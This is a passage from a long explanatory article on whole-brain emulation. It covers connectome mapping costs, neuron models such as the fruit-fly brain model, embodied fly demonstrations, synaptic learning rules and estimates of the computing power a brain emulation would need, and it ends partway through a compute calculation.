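Researchers can avoid tracing errors by making each neuron easier to tell from its neighbours. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses harmless viruses to deliver genes for 18 small proteins to the brain of a living mouse. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and makes the corresponding proteins throughout its branches. After the mouse's death, researchers expand the tissue and stain for each protein in turn. The record of which of the 18 proteins are present serves as the neuron's barcode. If two fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if nobody can trace the fibre between them.

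Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, calculates that 18 proteins allow 262,144 (2^18) combinations, or barcodes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so on average about 270 would share each barcode. Two neurons with the same barcode cause confusion only if they are close together or connected. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues consider a 25-protein code, which has 33.5 million combinations. If a neuron connects to 5,000 others, the chance that one of them shares its barcode is about 0.015%.

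In E11 Bio's first large test, on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than using a single colour. The main obstacle is getting the barcodes into every cell. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. Neurons also must make the barcode proteins while alive, so using the method on a person would require gene therapy for the whole brain before death.

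Google's PATHFINDER needs no genetic changes. It starts with short fragments of neurons and proposes many ways of joining them. A second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, then scores how plausible the overall shape of each proposed neuron is. Google's team reported that this made proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a mouse. The test used axons in a very clean set of electron microscope images, and the gain could be smaller on lower-quality images.

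*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a model trained on 1,795 verified mouse axons to generate artificial ones, which human experts could not tell from real ones. Adding millions of these to PATHFINDER's training data reduced errors by 4.4%, enough to save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. This implies that proofreading would take about 3,600 person-years without the artificial axons.

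Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, which provides a check:

5 × 10^11 cubic micrometres ÷ 67,200 per hour ≈ 7.4 million hours ≈ 3,700 person-years

The two results agree closely, so the speed must be for a person working with PATHFINDER. A mouse brain would therefore still need a lot of human work, though other tools may reduce it. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that learned from corrections people had already made to the male fly's map. It attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a proofreader four years. The software could also have provided 90% of the benefit of one kind of guided proofreading at a fifth of the cost.

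### How long would a mouse take?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a plan for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons's summary, Wellcome estimated that the project would take up to 17 years, with 20 microscopes running for about five of them, and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. Finishing it in 15 years would require more than 6,000 full-time workers.

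Three years later, Schons thinks a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million. He bases this on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. The table compares Payne's breakdown of Wellcome's costs with what the newer methods might achieve.

| Stage | Wellcome, 2023 | With newer methods |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | about $30 million, if light microscopes do the same work for a tenth of the cost |
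| Aligning images and tracing by software | $800 million | $8–80 million, if Payne's expected savings hold |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $74 million at $10 an hour, or $370 million at $50 |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $110–480 million |

Nearly all the saving comes from proofreading, and Schons's $100 million is just below the new range. Later in the same essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, even if software does almost all the proofreading. The higher figure is easier to believe because the lower one requires every method to work as well on a whole brain as its developers hope. The methods are also hard to combine, since barcodes need expanded tissue, while Google tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images.

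The new range also leaves out storage. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Payne says keeping them in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. The mapping team would have to compress the images as they came in. One existing method makes such images 128 times smaller without harming the tracing.

Wellcome's imaging estimate may also be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that advanced electron microscopes cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. At those rates, running 20 microscopes for five years would cost $0.9 billion to $4.4 billion, although a dedicated centre could probably run them more cheaply.

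In theory, a mouse brain could be mapped in five years. At LICONN's present speed, 74 microscopes could image it in that time. About 740 proofreaders could do the remaining 3,700 person-years of work in five years, but they couldn't start until there were images to check. Payne proposed a similar schedule in December 2024, with the volume that E11 Bio could map growing tenfold each year. Starting from a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, it would pass 500 cubic millimetres just before the end of the fifth year. E11 Bio was looking for partners at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic.

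Current mouse projects are much smaller. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme that includes two efforts to map up to 10 cubic millimetres each, or about 2% of a mouse brain. Changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the larger effort, led by Harvard, but the work appeared to be continuing without NIH funding. Schons says the programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033, which is already later than his five-year timeline. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a British programme that will start with smaller vertebrates and move on to the mouse.

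Researchers outside these projects expect a map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026). Januszewski and Rieger, who work on PATHFINDER, wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing whole mammal brains "remains far out of reach". They know the software's limits firsthand, so their caution deserves more weight than Schons's estimate, which is best read as what a well-funded project might achieve if little went wrong.

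### Scaling up to a human

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is 2,400 times the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain. Multiplying the imaging times by 2,400 gives:

| Method | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN's detail at ExA-SPIM's speed (not yet built) | 7 | 16,000 |

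Imaging a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 electron microscopes, and only a handful of sites worldwide now have several fast ones. If the cost also grew 2,400-fold from mouse to human, Wellcome's estimate of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain would become $480–720 billion.

Faster optics would make the imaging affordable for a government. Sixteen thousand microscopes at ExA-SPIM's price would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and could finish in a year. Staff, chemicals and computers would be extra. Five rounds of staining would take five years or five times as many microscopes. Handling the tissue would also be a large job, because after 16-fold expansion the brain would be more than two metres wide and fill about five cubic metres. Technicians would have to prepare it in a huge number of small pieces without losing track of any fibre that crossed a cut.

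Proofreading is further from being practical. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years for a mouse work out at just under three hours per neuron. If a human neuron took 3.5 hours, the total would be

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

or 150 million people working for a year. At $10 an hour, they would cost $3 trillion. The true figure could well be higher. If the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex each took 40 hours, like the large mouse neurons, they alone would need 640 billion hours.

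At PATHFINDER's speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million person-years, and cost about $180 billion at $10 an hour. Proofreading would have to become another 180 times faster to bring the cost down to $1 billion. Applying an 84-fold speed-up to the 300 billion hours gives a lower figure of 3.6 billion, but this is less reliable because the 84 comes from a comparison with an older and slower estimate for mice.

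Software has a good chance of closing this large gap. Every neuron that people correct becomes training data for the next model, and Schons reports that many experts expect software to take over most proofreading soon. Assuming this, he multiplies his mouse estimate by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones, which could reuse the microscopes. A human brain actually has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the first connectome might cost more than twice his estimate unless the equipment gets cheaper.

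The raw images of a human brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes. That is 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, and about five million times the 500 terabytes needed to list the brain's connections. Compressing the images 128-fold would leave about 19 exabytes, which the largest data-centre companies could probably store. Discarding the images after tracing would save more space, but it would be risky while nobody knows which details an emulation needs. The same brain could not be scanned again to record a protein that the first scan had left out.

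## From a map to a working model

To simulate a brain from its complete connectome, a computer also needs a rule for how each neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a number for every quantity in that rule. Without these, the connectome is like a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the component values, so an engineer cannot use it to predict what the circuit will do.

### An equation for a neuron

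Many models built from connectomes use a rule called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming signals push the neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting level. If it reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires a spike and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this rule to the brain of a female fruit fly. Each neuron in their model obeys two equations:

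dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) ÷ T

dg/dt = −g ÷ τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting level, and g is the input from other neurons. T sets how quickly the voltage responds and τ how quickly the input fades. Whenever another neuron spikes, g jumps by

w = number of synapses between the two × (+1 or −1) × W

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. W is the strength of a single synapse.

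| Quantity | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | different for each pair | the map |
| Excites or inhibits | +1 or −1 | software's guess from the images |
| Resting voltage | −52 millivolts | earlier fly research |
| Threshold | −45 millivolts | earlier fly research |
| T | 20 milliseconds | earlier fly research |
| τ | 5 milliseconds | earlier fly research |
| Delay before a spike takes effect | 1.8 milliseconds | earlier fly research |
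| Rest period after a spike | 2.2 milliseconds | earlier fly research |
| W | 0.275 millivolts | adjusted to fit |

With these values, the voltage peaks at 16% of w about 9 milliseconds after an input arrives. One synapse therefore raises it by about 0.04 millivolts, while the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. A single spike from a neighbour will make a resting neuron fire only if at least about 160 synapses connect the two. If the neighbour fires 100 times a second, its inputs add up and about 50 synapses are enough.

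The map supplied only the first two rows of the table, the second indirectly. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what a connectome lacks, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Shiu and colleagues worked around these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and every synapse the same strength. More realistic models divide a neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged atoms through its membrane. According to Schons, a fairly simple digital neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers, and a detailed one can have millions.

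### Fitting the missing numbers

Researchers can estimate the missing numbers from recordings of living brains. They show an animal a stimulus, record its neurons, and give the model the same stimulus. Then they adjust the numbers until the model's neurons behave like the recorded ones, and test the model on recordings they didn't use to adjust it.

Watching neurons fire is often not enough to work out the numbers in a model, because different sets of numbers can produce the same activity. If neuron B always fires just after neuron A, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Researchers can tell which is true by switching A on and seeing whether B responds. They do this with optogenetics, which uses genetic changes to make chosen neurons respond to light.

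Another approach needs fewer recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system and adjusted the unknown numbers until the network could detect motion. The trained model predicted the activity of real neurons it had not learned from. This approach works when researchers know what a circuit is for, and they don't know that for most of the human brain.

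Recording neural activity is far behind mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues found no method that records more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. Implanted electrodes are fast enough to resolve spikes, but they usually pick up only about a thousand neurons and damage the tissue they pass through. Microscopes can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, using proteins that glow when a neuron is active. However, the microscopes sample each neuron only about 20 times a second, and the glow outlasts the spike.

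Schons assumes that a full recording needs 200 samples per neuron per second, which for a human brain means

86 billion neurons × 200 per second = 17.2 trillion samples per second

The mouse recordings capture 20 million samples a second, and the 17.2 trillion needed is 860,000 times that. In the 1980s, researchers could record about five cells at 200 samples a second, so the rate has risen 20,000-fold in roughly 40 years. At that pace, reaching 17.2 trillion would take another 55 years, but the trend is a poor guide because light cannot reach neurons deep in a living human brain, however fast the camera is.

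Even in worms, the best recordings capture about half the neurons when the animal is held still, and less than a third when it can move. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width each second and bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) gives a more hopeful account, describing tools for recording and stimulating neurons that already work at the scale of the whole worm. These tools are still some way from capturing every neuron in one animal as it behaves naturally.

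For brains larger than a cubic millimetre, Schons expects researchers to infer activity from dead tissue. They would record activity in small animals and then map the same animals' brains, learn how a neuron's shape and chemistry relate to its behaviour, and apply what they learned to human scans. He calls this approach speculative.

### Implants that decode speech

Recording a small part of the brain is enough to recover the words a person is trying to say. Surgeons can place electrodes on or in the area of a paralysed person's cortex that controls the mouth and throat. When the person tries to speak, software converts the activity into likely speech sounds, and a language model picks the most probable words. In 2023, a team at Stanford reported 62 words a minute and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported 78, both with about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024,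 a team at the University of California, Davis reported more than 97% accuracy, at about 32 words a minute in conversation.

At five bits a word, 78 words a minute is 6.5 bits per second, about half the rate of ordinary talk. Better implants could close that gap, which would greatly help someone who cannot speak. They would not extract knowledge any faster than an interview with a fluent speaker, because they read the commands for speech, and the person must first remember something and put it into words. With an implant that decoded silent inner speech, the person would not need to move their mouth but would still have to find the words, and the implant would miss tacit knowledge just as talking does.

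### Forty years with the worm

Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of it. Wiring is an especially incomplete guide to this animal because most of its neurons pass on smoothly varying signals instead of firing spikes, and some signals reach other neurons without crossing a synapse. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the anatomical connections alone were a poor predictor of how activity spread through the worm.

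*OpenWorm* describes an early project that joined a network of model neurons to a simulated body that could move through fluid or gel. BAAIWorm, a more detailed model from a team led by Lei Ma in Beijing, followed in December 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, chosen for their role in sensing and movement, with realistic shapes and ion channels. The simulated worm senses its surroundings, its neurons respond, its muscles move the body, and the movement changes what it senses next. It zigzags towards an attractive target, as real worms do.

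The wiring alone did not produce this behaviour. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* reports that the network's activity was unrealistic with only the structure in place. The team then adjusted the strength of the connections and whether each one excites or inhibits. BAAIWorm shows that a network with the worm's wiring can steer a worm's body. With so many adjustable numbers, other settings might have worked too, so the ones the team found may not be the worm's own. The model also cannot learn.

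Critics of brain emulation often argue that if we can't emulate the worm's 302 neurons, we have no hope of emulating the 86 billion in a human brain. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record for its size. This is a fair explanation of the delay, but it also means that a map can exist for 40 years without the other data needed for a working model.

### What the fly's wiring can predict

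The fly model did much better with far less fitting. It contains 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and W was the only number Shiu and colleagues adjusted. They set W so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

They then made chosen sensory neurons fire and watched the activity spread. Sugar neurons activated 45 neurons when firing 10 times a second and 455, or 0.4% of the brain, when firing 200 times a second. To find out which neurons feeding depends on, they cut the outputs of the 200 most active neurons, one at a time, and measured how much MN9's firing slowed.

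In Shiu and colleagues' model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, whereas many neurons in a living fly fire all the time. Schons writes that most of the virtual brain was silenced so as not to interfere with feeding, but Shiu and colleagues did not switch most of it off.

The results depended on the real wiring. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 runs, compared with all 100 for the true map. They also tested the model's predictions on live flies:

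- Activating each of 106 cell types separately, the model predicted that 11 would extend the proboscis. Ten of them did, along with four that it had missed.
- Of six neurons that the model predicted a fly needs in order to drink water, five proved necessary.
- Researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both points.
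- One group of touch neurons in the antennae has 78 synapses on a neuron that triggers grooming. The model predicted that the group would nevertheless fail to activate it strongly, and it did fail, possibly because other neurons inhibit the target at the same time.

Overall, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. This slightly overstates how well the model predicts, because only 14 of the 106 cell types in one test triggered proboscis extension. Always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time in that test, compared with 95% for the model. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84%. The last two results on the list are better evidence, since nobody could have predicted them just by counting synapses on the map.

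The model's failures point to what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, apparently by inhibiting a neuron that suppresses feeding. The model had no activity to inhibit, so Phantom had no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model, which lacks neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse. When the researchers disabled a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

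Changing W by 30% up or down reduced accuracy only to 85–88%. Some other assumptions mattered more. About a quarter of the fly's neurons use the transmitter glutamate, which can excite or inhibit other neurons. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it inhibits them. When they assumed that it excites them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

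### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae and then ate. Its chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Philip Shiu, the 2024 model's lead author, was on the team.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turned events such as a taste of sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons, ran the brain model, and read the activity of a few output neurons. One neuron set the walking speed, two controlled steering, and others started grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real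 flies, determined the leg movements.

A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body. Eon's team used a handful and chose by hand how strongly each affected movement. The simulated fly's visual system was running too, but the team called its activity "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. They compared their method to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for studying how a fly chooses where to go, but the video mostly shows the fly's body moving, and the method doesn't simulate the neurons that turn commands into those movements.

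The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes this objection in detail. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a body already able to walk and groom will turn almost any signal into fly-like behaviour, and so hides the brain model's mistakes. The setting was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing neurons shown beside the fly could easily mislead viewers, because they came from a separate model of the visual system. The foundation wants researchers to compare activity in the model with activity in a real fly.

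An experiment published that August showed that lifelike movement proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a worm's connectome to control a fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the worm's motor activity into forces on the fly's six legs. The result walked very much like a real fly, although worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues think randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well.

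The video of Eon's fly therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence for the 2024 fly model. This does not undermine the model, whose predictions held up in tests on live flies. Eon Systems itself warns against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

### Flies that play games

Because the male fly's map includes the nerve cord, a model built from it can in principle carry signals to the neurons that drive the muscles. After Google announced the map in September 2026, programmers quickly connected such models to video games. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes a version of Doom in which each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity triggers the controls. Another programmer used the model to steer Mario in Super Mario 64, but Mario ran into walls.

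Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of what he found did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on one song and could not play others, so it was barely using what it saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or changed the connectome's own numbers using ordinary AI training methods. The fly's wiring then matters little, as in the worm that walked like a fly. Mineault enjoyed the projects and thinks some real science may come of them, but getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem.

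A convincing demonstration would need to compare the fly's connectome with a shuffled version. If the shuffled version plays Doom just as well after the same training, the fly's wiring contributed nothing. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in 2024.

### Predicting a fish's brain

The larval zebrafish allows a stricter test, because its brain is small and transparent enough to record almost completely. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. It scores models on how well they predict each neuron's activity from an earlier part of the recording, so a model cannot score well just by producing plausible swimming.

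Researchers are also mapping the synapses of the same fish. When they finish, they can test whether models given the wiring predict activity better than models given only past activity, and by how much. Schons expected the map in 2026. He puts the project's cost at more than $10 million since 2019 and says it took hundreds of attempts to get recordings and a scan from the same animal.

Even a perfect score would not prove that a model was an emulation, because the model could predict the next few seconds from patterns in the recording alone. It would be a harder test to stimulate neurons into a state that the recording never showed and check whether the model predicts the response.

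### Learning and the update rules

Most of these models keep the strength of their synapses fixed. The 2024 fly model can respond to sugar, but it cannot learn that a smell predicts sugar, because experience doesn't change its connections. The fly model that played Doom had the same limitation. Whenever it took damage, its programmer sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment. In a living fly, dopamine causes learning by changing synapses, but the model's synapses were fixed, so the pulse acted only as another input.

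A human emulation with fixed synapses would resemble someone with severe amnesia. It might answer a question, since the brain can hold information in ongoing activity for a few seconds, but it would not remember the conversation later. This might be good enough for extracting knowledge, because an interviewer could restart the emulation before each question and still reach everything the person had known when they died. The emulation would be of little use as a colleague, because it could not remember what happened earlier in the day.

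To learn, an emulation needs update rules, which say how neurons and synapses change with experience. The changes happen on very different timescales:

| Timescale | What changes | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | voltages and spikes | good; not an update rule but the basic response to input |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | a synapse briefly strengthens or weakens after a burst of spikes | fairly good |
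| Minutes to hours | synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | rules from laboratory experiments, uncertain in natural conditions |
| Days to weeks | synapses form and disappear | poor |

One well-known rule for lasting changes depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by

A × e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the time between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ here is typically about 20 milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the largest change, and a gap of 60 produces 5%. If the neurons fire in the opposite order, the synapse weakens. Researchers worked this out by making pairs of neurons fire on a fixed schedule, which is unlike the irregular activity of a brain in use. Chemicals such as dopamine can also alter the rule or even reverse it.

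Small mistakes in an update rule can accumulate. If a rule made a synapse 0.1% too strong each day, the synapse would be 44% too strong after a year (1.001^365 ≈ 1.44). Real neurons can pull their activity back towards a normal level, but they do this through update rules that a model would also need to get right. Drugs give some idea of what an error might do. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can stop people forming new memories without first rewiring the brain.

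A brain scan cannot reveal the rules, because it captures each synapse once. To see how a synapse changes, researchers need to know its state before and after some known activity, and preserving the tissue for the first image ends the experiment. They have several partial ways round this:

- Microscopes can follow the same synapses in a living animal for weeks, but only a small number near the surface, and with far less detail than a scan of dead tissue.
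- Laboratories could grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in the same way, and preserve them at different times. Each dish gives one moment, and together they approximate a film. At an assumed $100 a measurement, a million would cost $100 million and 100 million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the rules would require, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.
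- A computer could simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rule from their chemistry. This needs a great deal of computing power, and the chemistry has to be right.
- Researchers could train groups of flies or fish for different lengths of time, then record and map them all. Fly brains are similar enough from one animal to the next to make such comparisons useful.

The last option is closest to what Schons proposes. He suggests spending about $100 million on a production line for recording and scanning whole insect or fish brains, partly to study how they change. If update rules are much the same in everyone, researchers would need to measure them only once per cell type, and a scan would supply the rest. Genetic differences between people could make that too optimistic.

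### How much detail is enough?

Neuroscientists disagree about which features of a brain a model has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues list candidates beyond neurons and synapses, including hormones, neuropeptides, gap junctions, and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Some experts think a faithful emulation might have to represent individual molecules and their shapes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that only experiments can settle the question.

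The 2024 fly model is the best evidence that a model can predict a lot with little biological detail. It gave every neuron identical properties and left out hormones, glia and gap junctions, yet it predicted which cells control feeding. But feeding and grooming are short, largely inborn reactions. Eon Systems points out that a living fly responds differently to the same taste depending on whether it is hungry, aroused or about to lay eggs, and the model represents none of these states.

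Success with flies may also not carry over to people. Mineault notes that wiring varies little from one fly brain to another and accounts for much of what the brain does, whereas learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex. A model that treats every synapse as equally strong might therefore reproduce most of a fly's reflexes but lose most of a person's memories.

Schons would require a working model to include at least the wiring, realistic neural activity, some non-neuronal cells, hormones and similar signals, and synapses that change. No existing model has all of these. He also accepts that a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels, many more than the 20 or so that researchers have managed so far.

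Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording and mapping small animals as completely as possible to find out which details a model needs. Researchers could, for example, remove gap junctions from a working fish model and see whether its predictions got worse. The details needed also depend on the emulation's purpose, as Carboncopies Foundation points out. A model for testing epilepsy drugs could combine data from many brains. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic in this way, because no single person can supply enough data, and such a model would not contain any particular person's knowledge.

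## How much computing power an emulation needs

A generic emulation would need as large a computer as a copy of a particular person, because it would have just as many neurons and synapses to update. Estimates of the computing power of a human brain run from 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. Part of this spread comes from confusing the computing power a machine needs to do what a brain does, by any method, with the computing power it needs to copy how the brain does it. Copying normally takes more computing power, because an emulation has to reproduce even those parts of the brain that an engineer could replace with something simpler.

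### Doing what a brain does

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

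1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec put the brain at 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. As a check, he compared this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

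He expected hardware this fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, which was a good forecast. By 2020, a $10,000 chip had a peak speed of 10^14 FLOP/s.

Moravec's figure for the brain is less reliable. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapts to different lighting. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina.

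The step from retina to brain is just as uncertain. The retina has about 100 million neurons, and the brain has only 860 times as many. Scaling by neurons instead of size would cut Moravec's total to about 10^12. Carlsmith finds scaling factors from a thousand to a million defensible. The method can give totals from 10^12 to 10^20, depending on the scaling factor and the model of the retina.

Carlsmith puts more weight on counting spikes. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of a spike at one synapse, the range is

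low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 operation = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 operations = 10^17 FLOP/s

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount, and he expects learning and the brain's slower chemical signals to fit within the same range. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

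Physics suggests a similar upper limit. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer and not the psychologist who measured memory, sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain must erase at least one bit to do the work of one computer operation, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s should be enough to match it. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument persuasive but not conclusive.

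All these figures would probably be enough, but the minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are sufficient but not how few would do. The figures also cover only running a finished system, not training it. One image-recognition program he mentions used a billion times as many operations in training as it needs to classify a picture. An emulation would skip most of this training because the scanned brain has already learned, but researchers would still have to fit any values missing from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much computing power that would take.

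### Copying how it works

The computing power an emulation needs depends mainly on how much biological detail it includes. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the requirement for each level of detail by multiplying the number of things a model must track by the operations per update and the updates per second. They then extended trends in computer prices to find when $1 million would buy the necessary machine. They used two trends for speed because the cost of a given speed had been falling at different rates, tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

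| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes | Memory for $1 million | Speed for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Speed for $1 million, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | by 2008 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
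| Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2034 | 2048 | 2093 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2038 | 2052 | 2100 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2043 | 2063 | 2119 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2069 | 2111 | 2201 |

A project with $1 billion could reach the necessary speed 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years earlier on the other trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical level (the third row) is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

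The second row seems to contain an error. With 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection per update, and 1,000 updates a second, the total is 10^19 FLOP/s, not 10^18. Correcting this would make the dates about four years later on the faster trend and six years later on the slower one.

Several of the dates have passed, including both speed dates for groups of neurons and the 2019 date for single spikes, but the hardware didn't necessarily arrive on time. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, does 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 4 × 10^14 per million dollars. Extrapolating the supercomputer trend gave 2,500 times as much for 2019, while extrapolating the ordinary-computer trend gave about 3 × 10^14 for 2020. A million dollars' worth of the $10,000 chips would have reached 10^16 in 2020, at their peak speed and excluding the cost of connecting them. The slower, ordinary-computer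 trend was therefore the better guide, and the 2033 date for the electrical level looks much too early for a million-dollar machine.

### Counting the chips

Zanichelli and colleagues give a more recent estimate for a moderately detailed model. It divides each neuron into five compartments and tracks the ion channels in each. It includes the brief changes in synapses after a burst of spikes, but not lasting learning. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second:

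neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10,000 updates × 345 operations ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 10,000 updates × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

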